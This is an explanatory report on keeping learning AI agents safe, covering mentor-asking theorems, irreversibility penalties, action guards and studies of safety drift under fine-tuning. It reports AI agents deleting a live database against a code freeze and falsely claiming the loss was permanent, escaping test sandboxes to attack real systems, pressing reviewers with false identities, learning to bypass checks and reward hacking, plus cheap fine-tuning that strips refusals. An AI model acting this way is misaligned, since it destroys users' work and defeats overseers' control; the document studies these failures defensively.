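The agent in this example can't succeed because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues' second theorem covers mentors whose policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. For these mentors, there is an algorithm for which both the regret and the share of rounds spent asking tend to zero. The agent ends up nearly as safe as the mentor and almost independent of it.

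Whether a class of policies is "learnable" here depends on measures such as its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its policies can sort in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "delete any record older than k years" have a VC dimension of 1. They can delete or keep any single record, but no such rule can delete the newer of two records and keep the older. The theorem applies if the VC dimension is finite and the situations the agent meets are not too concentrated on a few awkward cases. It also applies when an opponent chooses every situation, if the class is finite on a stricter measure called the Littlestone dimension.

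The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. It asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weight of the policies that predicted the wrong answer. When it acts, it usually follows a policy with a high weight, which limits how often it is wrong. Before acting, it also finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor took the action it is proposing. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor what to do. This limits the harm from each mistake, because a mistake can happen only close to a case where the same action was right. Together, these limits make the total harm from mistakes tend to zero.

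The learner compares its situation only with cases where the mentor took the same action. If the office agent proposes to delete a record, 10,000 similar records that staff archived would not count in favour of deletion. The agent would need to find a similar record that staff deleted.

### When an action changes what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues adds rewards for useful work and lets the agent's actions determine which situations it faces later. The agent cannot return from some situations, nobody resets it, and it may never see exactly the same situation twice.

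The standard of comparison is also stricter. The mentor and the agent start from the same point and act separately, and the agent's regret is the difference between their total rewards. An agent that falls into Hell is still judged against the mentor's total reward, even if it acts as well as possible from then on. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret grows by nearly the full reward in every later round.

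Plaut and colleagues proved that, under similar assumptions about learnability, an agent in such a world can make both its average regret and its rate of asking the mentor for help tend to zero. They took an ordinary learner that gets feedback in every round, converted it into one that gets feedback only when it asks, and added the rule about asking in unfamiliar situations. They then showed that an agent guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this general sense will also earn nearly as much as the mentor, without any change to the algorithm. As far as they know, nobody had proved this for a world with infinitely many situations and no resets.

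This result is important for anyone who thinks that learning and irreversible action can't be combined in principle. It is much less useful as a guide to building an office agent, mainly because of the number of questions the learner may ask. The bound on that number grows with the number of rounds n as n^((2d+1)/(2d+2)), where d is the number of features needed to describe a situation. The table shows this expression as a share of all rounds. It leaves out the other factors in the bound, so it illustrates the rate of growth and doesn't predict how often a real agent would ask.

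| Features (d) | 1 million rounds | 1 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 50 | 87% | 82% |

A customer record has far more than ten features that might matter. The agent has to ask so often because it starts with no knowledge and must cover the whole range of situations with questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that earlier examples would help considerably, and most firms have some in their old files. But they say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

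### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a different kind of cautious agent. It keeps a list of descriptions of how the world might work, each with a probability that it updates as it learns. It takes the most probable descriptions until together they cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief, then chooses the policy whose worst result under any of them is best. It lets a mentor decide instead if the mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst result, or if every option could turn out to be worthless.

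This agent doesn't need its designers to list every disaster in advance, which they couldn't do anyway. Take any event that has never happened, such as the deletion of a record under court order. The agent can consider a possible world that is identical to the real one until that event occurs, after which all rewards stop forever. Because the event has never occurred, the agent's experience contains no evidence against that world. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering it, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will either do something else or ask.

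Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause such an event is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where β is the share of belief that the agent covers, w is the probability it gave at the start to the true description of the world, and c is how probable it considered the disastrous version relative to the true one. Suppose w is one in 1,000 and c is one in 100. To keep the risk below 1 per cent, β has to be 99.99999 per cent. An agent as pessimistic as that will regard a great many harmless new things as possible disasters and will ask about them. Designers can improve the figures by letting the mentor make all the decisions for a long initial period, so that the agent already gives the true description a high probability when it begins to act.

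The agent can do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, one of which yields twice the reward of the other. The mentor has taken both actions, so neither is new. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose the more rewarding one more than half the time.

However, computing this is impossible in practice except for very simple sets of possible worlds. Cohen and Hutter hope that workable approximations will keep the same properties. They also mention experiments by Gaskett in which an older, more extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

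### Holding back when there is nobody to ask

Many agents will have no mentor available when they have to decide. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero. Acting means following a policy the agent has already learned. The reward for acting is at most 1, but there is no limit on how negative it can be. The policy works well in familiar conditions, and its results change only gradually as conditions become less familiar.

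They proved that caution is necessary. If extremely unfamiliar cases are common enough, an agent that acts in the first round whatever it sees can have infinite expected regret from that round alone. Many standard algorithms would make this mistake because they begin by trying each action once. They also proved that caution isn't always sufficient. If every case is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can reliably learn when to act, and the agent's best choice is to abstain every time.

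Liaw and Plaut's algorithm falls between these extremes. It draws a boundary around the familiar cases and always abstains outside it. It divides the cases inside the boundary into small groups and acts in each group until the results show that acting there does harm. Its average regret tends to zero if the cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

So within the boundary, the agent acts when it is unsure, because abstaining would teach it nothing about what would have happened. The boundary is meant to keep its mistakes from being catastrophic. "Catastrophic" here means large compared with the number of rounds, and Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any given loss stops being catastrophic if the agent works for long enough. This definition fits a trading program, which may earn back a bad loss over a million later trades, but not a fatal dose or a lethal strike, for which the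 theorem offers no more than the ordinary guarantees do.

### How good the mentor has to be

A guarantee that an agent will do nearly as well as its mentor is only as good as the mentor. If a firm's own staff would sooner or later wrongly delete an important record, an agent that learns from them may do the same, and its regret relative to their performance could still be zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes use altogether if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. The freeze-first position has the same problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as a correct answer in the tests.

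In these models, the mentor also has to choose the action when the agent asks for help, whereas most office software proposes an action and asks the user to approve it. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never take a dangerous series of actions, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and yet fail to see the danger when somebody else proposes it. For example, a clerk who would never have thought of merging two databases before deleting the duplicates may not notice that the merge has marked the wrong records as duplicates. Approval is therefore weaker protection than the mentoring the theorems assume, even if the clerk reads every request.

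In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor also follows one fixed policy. Real staff disagree with one another, change their minds and leave, and the law on keeping records changes. An agent that has almost stopped asking because it has learned the old rule would be slow to discover the new one. A firm could make the agent treat every record as unfamiliar again after the rules change, but somebody would have to remember to do it.

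### When waiting does harm

Abstaining is usually a safe default for the office agent. If it leaves a doubtful record alone, the firm pays a little more for storage and can still delete the record next week. Waiting therefore does little harm, even if the agent is unsure about many records.

In other settings, the default may be dangerous. A driverless car that stops in the fast lane because it doesn't recognise something is still in danger, and a dosing system that waits for a doctor may wait too long. If each abstention carries a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, then by the earlier arithmetic the chance of getting through 1,000 abstentions without one is 37 per cent. Liaw and Plaut's guarantee does not hold here, because it depends on abstaining being worth exactly zero. A mentor can still help, but only by answering in time. Without a mentor, Cohen and Hutter's agent would have the same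 problem, because its only remedy when every option might be worthless is to hand over the decision.

A system with no safe default action and no mentor who can answer quickly has to act on its best guess, so holding back doesn't protect it. The case for learners that hold back is therefore strongest where delay does little harm. This includes most deletions, payments and outgoing messages, but not some of the medical and military decisions in which people most want a cautious machine.

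### Strange cases that look familiar

An agent can hold back in unfamiliar situations only if it can recognize them. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can always measure how far a situation is from those it has seen. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

Even a good detector may not be enough. Suppose one record in 1,000 is unlike anything the agent has seen and would cause it to make a disastrous deletion, and the detector catches 99 per cent of these records. The agent then makes a disastrous deletion once in every 100,000 records on average, and its chance of getting through 100,000 records without one is again about 37 per cent. Making the detector more sensitive would catch more of the dangerous records, but it would also send staff more questions about ordinary ones, and people who answer hundreds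 of needless questions a day stop reading them.

Some dangerous cases look ordinary. If a court orders the firm to keep a customer's record and the order is in a lawyer's inbox, the record looks just like thousands that staff have deleted. The agent would find a very similar record that staff deleted, and delete this one without asking. The proofs exclude this by assuming that the agent can observe everything relevant. In an office, people would have to make that true, for instance by marking every protected record before the agent sees it.

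Learning can also damage a system's caution. In the formal models, the designers fix the rule for when to ask, and learning changes only the beliefs and examples to which the rule applies. Language models usually don't separate the two, so further training can change how readily they ask, as it did when Cursor's Composer model began asking needless questions. If Cursor's reward had favoured speed, Composer could as easily have learned to stop asking, and people might not have noticed until a file went missing.

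Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the rule for when to ask outside the part of the system that learns. A separate program could compare each proposed deletion with a list of past deletions that staff had made themselves, and block any that had no close match. The agent could go on learning about records every day, but it could not change the program, the measure of similarity or the list. Staff would add to the list, and the developers would test and freeze the program and the measure of similarity. The program would still not detect the court order in the lawyer's inbox.

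## The case for guarding the action and not the learner

A program that compares each proposed deletion with a list of past ones would work just as well on an agent that stopped learning a year ago. People who hold the fourth position conclude that rules should not depend on whether the agent is learning. A record that somebody needs is just as lost whether or not the agent that deleted it has changed since its last test. The best evidence for this position is a series of incidents in which learning at the time seems to have played little or no part.

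### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr reports that Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

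The agent then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually. The deletion was reversible, but according to SaaStr the false statement nearly prevented the recovery. People who believe a loss is permanent may not look for the backup until it has expired.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one, improve its tools for restoring earlier versions, and add a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. Neither account mentions whether the model's weights were changing, and none of these fixes depends on whether they were. Lemkin's written order had been the only barrier between the agent and the live data. With separate databases, the agent could have ignored the order and still deleted only test data.

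### Security tests that reached real systems

A year later, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real systems during security tests. OpenAI was the first to do so. In July 2026, its models escaped the isolated environment where they were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

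*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs. It reports three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and deleted a user's account.

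The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that OpenAI's models also broke into a real website that summer, during a test by an outside firm.

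None of the three organisations states whether the weights were fixed. They probably were, since laboratories normally test saved checkpoints, and AISI tests other companies' models without training them. If so, frozen models did this damage. Requiring a test before any irreversible action would not have prevented it either, because the damage happened during the tests.

OpenAI's case partly supports the worry about learning. Its agents had begun to get around their restrictions during reinforcement learning in May and June. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits systems became more frequent over one training run, and that training then reinforced them. Learning may therefore have helped produce the model that did the damage, even if the learning had stopped by July.

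The agents also left notes for one another on an internal server, and later agents used what earlier ones had found. At AISI, agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. The agents were still learning as a group in this way, although nobody had given them a shared memory. Developers can't keep a system fully frozen unless they control where it can write, so even a rule that requires freezing depends on guarding some actions.

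Several specialists blamed the test environments. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum of Above Security called the incidents "preventable security mistakes". Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the organisations had made different errors, but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, was more worried about the models, because agents from several developers had chosen methods their operators had not authorised. The developers had strong commercial reasons to train this behaviour out and had not managed to. Better barriers around the model would help whether the fault lies in the test environments or in the models.

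OpenAI's follow-up test supports this. A model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI ran the July tests without them to see what the models were capable of, so none of these counts indicates how often such things happen in ordinary use.

### How the safeguards work

A guard sits between an agent and whatever it acts on. It receives a proposed action, such as "delete these 400 records", and allows, delays, changes or blocks it. The firewall that exposed the agent ROME during its training was a guard.

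The simplest guard is to require a person's confirmation before the system acts. Anthropic also tries to train its models to ask for confirmation on their own. Its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude models should behave, accepts that waiting for a person can slow down a long task, and suggests that Claude keep working in the meantime and make its choices easy to reverse. But it calls for special caution before destructive actions, when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh how reversible a harm would be when deciding whether to help with something, and the company hopes to avoid, for now, giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back. But a model can fail to follow this guidance, as Opus 4.7 did when it deleted the user's account later that year.

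Delaying an irreversible action gives people time to notice a mistake. The office agent's delete command could hide a record for 30 days before erasing it. If a colleague asks for the record in the second week, staff can restore it. But the delay wouldn't help a former employee who needs the record three years later to prove a pension entitlement.

A staging copy is a duplicate on which the agent makes its changes first. Staff compare the duplicate with the original and apply the changes only if they look right. They would probably notice if 4,000 records had disappeared instead of the expected 400, but they might not notice that one of the 400 was under a court order. Staging also can't show how outsiders will react to a message or a payment.

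Backups protect only the data they include. According to Replit's documentation, restoring an earlier version of a project leaves its database unchanged by default, and the live database has to be restored separately. A user who sees the old code return could easily assume the data has returned too. The agent also must not have permission to delete the backups.

Spending limits cap total harm without requiring anyone to judge individual actions. A firm can limit deletions the same way. If the agent may delete 50 records a day and somebody reviews the deletions every Friday, it can wrongly delete at most 250 in a working week. A limit is less useful where a single action can be disastrous, as with a lethal strike.

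Engineers can also change the tools. An agent that has an "archive" command and no "delete" command cannot erase a record through that tool, whatever it has learned. Smaller design details matter too, because the same edit from the same model can do hidden damage with one tool and not with another. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested 640 code edits. When a file had shifted by one line, tools that placed the edit by line number corrupted 99.1 per cent of files without reporting an error. Tools that searched for the text they were replacing generally failed visibly instead.

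### What happens when agents must confirm

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that had done their work correctly and then faced a user who wrongly accused them of a mistake. With no safeguard, agents damaged good work by "correcting" it 41.9 per cent of the time. A gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited new evidence, or the user confirmed a second time, cut this to 11.9 per cent. Telling the agent to find such evidence first did nearly as well, cutting it to 13.2 per cent. The results combine two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3.

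Instructions worked much less well for Lemkin, and one of Anthropic's experiments suggests why. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder to leave systems outside the task alone. The model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 per cent when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40 per cent when it had taken three. Without a reminder it never stopped. A guard that responds at the moment of the action has the advantage that its message is always recent.

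A guard may also need to offer the agent a way to stop. Anthropic's internal research model began looking elsewhere after its assigned target had shut down. When Anthropic reran the episode and told the model it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it quit within four turns every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times in a separate incident, but a fault in the test software kept it running.

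We can't yet rely on agents to ask for a check themselves. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but in the other a small change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, means it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs, and 13 models did so in fewer than half.

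Some agents recognised the problem only after taking the irreversible step. When asked to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one, they cancelled first and then found no suitable seat. Developers have since released stronger models, but Liu and colleagues found that knowing when to stop was largely independent of skill at the tasks, so greater capability alone may not help much.

### Measuring what an action closes off

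Somebody has to know which actions are irreversible to use any of these guards selectively. Reinforcement learning researchers have tried to calculate this instead of listing such actions by hand.

In a simple example, a robot is in a room of ten squares, with a box between it and the exit. It earns 10 points for reaching the exit and loses 1 for each step. The short route takes five steps and pushes the box into a corner. The robot can push but not pull, so it can never get the box out. The long route takes seven steps and pushes the box sideways, to where the robot can push it back. The short route earns 5 points and the long one 3, so a robot that only maximizes points traps the box.

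Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, add a penalty for the situations that an action puts out of reach. Let s be the situation the robot has produced, b the situation it would otherwise be in, and N the number of possible situations. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to situation x and 0 if it cannot. The penalty is

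(1/N) × Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

With ten squares, there are 90 ways to place the robot and the box on different squares. Suppose the robot can reach all of them at the start. Once the box is in the corner, only the nine arrangements with the box there remain, so the penalty is 81/90, or 0.9. Pushing the box sideways puts nothing out of reach, so its penalty is 0. If the designers multiply the penalty by 10 and subtract it once, the short route scores 5 − 9 = −4 points. The robot now takes the long route, even though the designers gave it no rule about boxes or corners.

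Choosing b is surprisingly difficult. If b is the situation at the start, the robot is also penalized for irreversible changes that other people make, which gives it a reason to prevent them. An office agent designed this way might try to stop staff from deleting records. If b is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the robot may undo its good work. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The robot could then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems in their small test worlds by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

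A computer can list 90 arrangements, but not every possible state of an office. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure instead how an action changes the robot's ability to pursue a set of other goals, which can be random. If Qᵢ is how well the robot could do at goal i after an action, the penalty is in essence the average of

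|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Suppose one goal is to bring the box to the left wall and another is to stand by the door. Trapping the box might reduce the first value from 0.8 to 0 and leave the second unchanged, which gives a penalty of 0.4. Gains are penalized too, so the robot also has a reason not to acquire more power than its task requires. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli showed that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in much larger grid worlds, with a modest reduction in task performance.

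A system can also learn from experience which actions are irreversible. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a network to predict which of two moments from the same run came first. If a robot often moves back and forth between two squares, the order is unpredictable. But if a box is in the open at one moment and in a corner at the other, the moment with the box in the open always comes first. Pairs that always occur in one order probably have an irreversible step between them. The agent can use this estimate as a penalty while it explores, or as a filter that rejects any action that seems too hard to reverse. In simple tests, the method eliminated side effects entirely. It also helped an agent play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one bad push can make the level impossible.

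This method needs no labels, but the agent has to see irreversible events, or recordings of them, before it can recognise them. It can also mistake the passage of time for irreversibility. If every screenshot of the office's database showed the date, the network could put them in order by date without learning anything about deletion. None of the three methods can identify which irreversible actions are mistakes, because correctly deleting an expired record is just as irreversible as wrongly deleting one that the law requires the firm to keep.

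### Classifying the tools of language-model agents

For language-model agents, researchers have moved from measuring situations to classifying tools. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools, with 333 rated as having no effect and 115 as irreversible. Whether an action can be undone often depends on the details of the request, so the ratings come with rules for particular uses. The system treats any request it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

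Waghmare and Sufi's results show how much judgement the ratings involve. When Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with the help of an AI system and rated 148, only 75 ratings matched the registry, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. The differences were often over whether outsiders might have seen a change or who could reverse it. Sufi was the only reviewer and also an author, so the figure doesn't measure the registry's accuracy. Toolmakers' labels disagreed with the registry for 118 of the 481 tools Waghmare and Sufi could compare. For 20 of these, a guard that relied on the labels would have allowed an action when the registry required approval.

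A rating can also be right in general and wrong in a particular case. Git, a program that records versions of code, has a standard way to undo a saved change, so the registry rated saving as restorable. But when Waghmare and Sufi tried the undo while combining two versions, it didn't restore everything. Other checks before an action test whether a command is valid, not whether it can be undone. Althoubi's automatic checker caught 95.8 per cent of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of valid ones, but a valid command can still delete the wrong folder.

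The danger of an action can depend on what came before it. Visiting a web page is usually harmless, but an agent that has just read private files could send their contents out with the request. Waghmare and Sufi wrote a guard that accounts for this and tested it on 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Attackers had succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29. The guard would have asked for approval in all 29, while a simpler rule that required approval for every action that changes something would have done so in 18. The extra 11 all came from treating web visits as possible leaks, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

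### Approval by habit

In the 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. Only 119 of these runs both succeeded and needed no approval. At that rate, an office agent that handled 200 tasks a day would send staff about 315 requests. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take more than 50 minutes a day. Nearly all the requests would be harmless, so many staff would start to approve them without reading them.

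A guard that makes actions reversible should need to make fewer requests. Waghmare and Sufi simulated this by saving a copy of a file before the agent added to it. The copies restored all 15 eligible files exactly. But only one of the 15 changes came from an ordinary run, so the copies removed only one of the 1,904 requests. Agents that mostly edit private files would benefit more.

In AISI's incident, a person refused the malicious code even though the agent used false identities to press for approval, which shows that human review can work. But that reviewer was examining an unexpected contribution from a stranger, rather than one of hundreds of routine requests in a day. AISI also warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. Confirmation is likely to work best when requests are rare and each one explains what would be lost. For the office agent, that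 might mean one list of deletions a week.

### Harm from small steps

A guard that checks one action at a time will also miss gradual misfiling, which can ruin the office's archive. Limiting the number of moves would stop useful work along with the errors.

Staff could instead check a random sample of the results. Suppose the agent misfiles 30 of the 3,000 records it handles each day. A daily check of 100 records then has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one error on the first day, and a 99 per cent chance within five days. By then the agent has misfiled about 150 records, which staff can still find if the firm keeps a log of every move. This check guards results over time, and it needs somebody who can recognise a misfiled record. If only one move in 100,000 were wrong, the same check would take years to find an error.

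### Learning to avoid the check

Suppose that permanent deletions need approval but edits do not. An agent can then destroy a record without triggering the check by blanking every field. If the agent's reward depends on finishing tasks quickly, and approval takes an hour, training will favour whatever gets the same result without approval. The agent only has to try the unguarded route once and receive a higher reward, even if it has no intention of deceiving anyone.

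OpenAI found that its agents' attempts to get around restrictions became more common during training and earned rewards. The company now trains its models with graders that reward them for stopping safely or asking when a task is broken. This could lead models to ask too often, since Cursor's Composer learned to ask needless questions when asking carried no penalty. Developers have to set the reward so that agents gain nothing by avoiding checks on their actions or by using them as an excuse not to act, and they may discover a mistake only after the agent's behaviour has changed.

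Guards are harder to bypass if they check an action's effects and ignore the agent's explanations. In the office, the database itself could block any change that removes information without approval, whatever command the agent uses. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. Its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

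A guard can work without any information about whether the agent is learning, but the people who maintain it need that information. A frozen agent may also find a gap in the guard, but once engineers have closed it, the same weights are less likely to produce a new way around. An agent that learns from its rewards can find another gap after any update. As long as a firm lets its office agent learn, it would therefore have to keep testing the guard against the current version of the agent, including its latest memories.

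## How much behaviour changes when a system learns in use

The case for freezing a system before it acts depends on whether learning changes how safely the system behaves. If a year of corrections left the office agent as careful as it was on its first day, freezing it would stop it improving and save very few records. Freezing only the weights would also achieve little if the agent's notes could change its behaviour just as much.

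Researchers have measured both kinds of change, mostly in language models. They usually count how often a model carries out harmful requests before and after it has learned something. Wrongly deleting a record is a different failure from obeying a harmful request, so these counts are only an indirect guide to how an office agent would behave.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

A model can lose some of its safety training while it learns something unrelated. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a common set of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 requests that broke the companies' usage policies, and had GPT-4 grade the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After one pass through the data, the share of replies with the worst grade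 rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2. A second ordinary dataset, Dolly, had a slightly smaller effect.

The models may have lost part of their safety training, or learning to be more helpful may have made them less likely to refuse. The damage was consistently among the worst for requests about malware, fraud and political campaigning, so a test that left these out would have made the models look safer than they were. Training with smaller batches and larger adjustments to the weights generally did more harm. This matters for a system that learns from a single firm, because it has far less data to put in each batch than Cursor does.

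Qi and colleagues also showed that a malicious user would need little data. Ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. Another ten examples, which contained nothing harmful but trained the model to adopt an obedient new identity, raised the rate from 0 to 87.3 per cent, and none of the filters the researchers tried flagged them. A developer who lets a model learn from its users therefore can't rely on screening out harmful text.

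### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also have much broader effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming tasks with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples for each. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and a person checking the data would be more likely to miss it. Correct advice on the same subjects did not make the model malicious.

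A model can also become broadly misaligned without bad examples to copy. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. No firm would do that on purpose, but a more realistic experiment used models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. These models scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but they deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often than before. Live products can produce the same kind of cheating, as Cursor found with Composer.

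The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment depends on the subject. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75 per cent of the programming answers. They warn that smaller shares could still do harm. An office agent would have to receive a great many wrong corrections to reach either level, unless its reward was faulty and therefore wrong nearly every time.

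A small amount of training can have a large effect because the model already contains the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, that corresponds to a toxic character. Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary model malicious, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four openly available models. Strengthening a single pattern made as many as 62 per cent of a model's answers misaligned. They traced the patterns to web pages about villains and domination, the kind of text used early in training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also concludes that the training draws on characters already present in the model.

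The size of a weight change is therefore a poor measure of drift in behaviour. A large update might teach a model a new filing system without changing how cautious it is, while a small one might bring out a character it learned years earlier.

The effect also occurs in larger open models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage varies from question to question. They also found that the original model's activations partly predicted which answers would go wrong, which might eventually help testers decide where to look.

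### One update after another

Few studies have followed a model through the many updates that learning in use involves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had set themselves coding problems and trained on their own attempts to solve them. All of these models became less safe, although the problems were not about anything harmful. When the researchers repeated the training on two small models for 200 steps, testing them every ten, safety declined gradually. They also tested an agent that had trained itself to operate a computer. After the training, it no longer avoided phishing sites or refused harmful instructions.

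The newest evidence comes from *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a study of planners, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path. The researchers updated two planners seven times each, using recordings of human drivers in a different group of situations each time. They then scored the updated planners from 0 to 1 on simulated 20-second drives.

| Version | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
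|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| After updating all the weights | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| After updating only an adapter | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Adapter, with some old examples mixed in | 0.454 | 0.828 |
| Adapter, with limits on changes that affect earlier lessons | 0.406 | 0.832 |

Neither of the two small gains is large enough to rule out chance. Li and colleagues repeated the series with a different random seed and with the groups in reverse order, for 24 runs in all, and no method measurably improved on the original planner. Training on all the situations at once recovered much of the loss, so part of the loss came from updating in sequence.

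The worst result in the table, 0.318, came suddenly. That planner's scores after its first six updates averaged about 0.79, close to its starting score, but the seventh update caused a collapse. It then failed 28 of the 48 test drives that the original version had passed. When the same groups were used in reverse order, the planner finished at 0.776. A regulator who had watched the first six updates would have had no reason to expect the collapse.

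The results also depended on the test. A quick test compares the path a planner proposes with the path the human driver took, and half of the 12 updated versions of PlanTF scored better on it than the original. All 12 did worse when they had to drive in simulation, where their own choices affected what happened next. The simulated drives are the better guide, but they take longer, and a company that updates its model every few hours will be tempted to rely on the quick test.

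Li and colleagues trained these planners on existing recordings, sorted into groups to imitate a series of updates, rather than on the road. A real fleet would probably collect a more varied mixture. The experiment also measured driving skill, whereas the studies of language models mostly measured refusals. Driving skill and refusals can both change a great deal even when the training data contains nothing obviously wrong.

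### Memory can change behaviour as much as training

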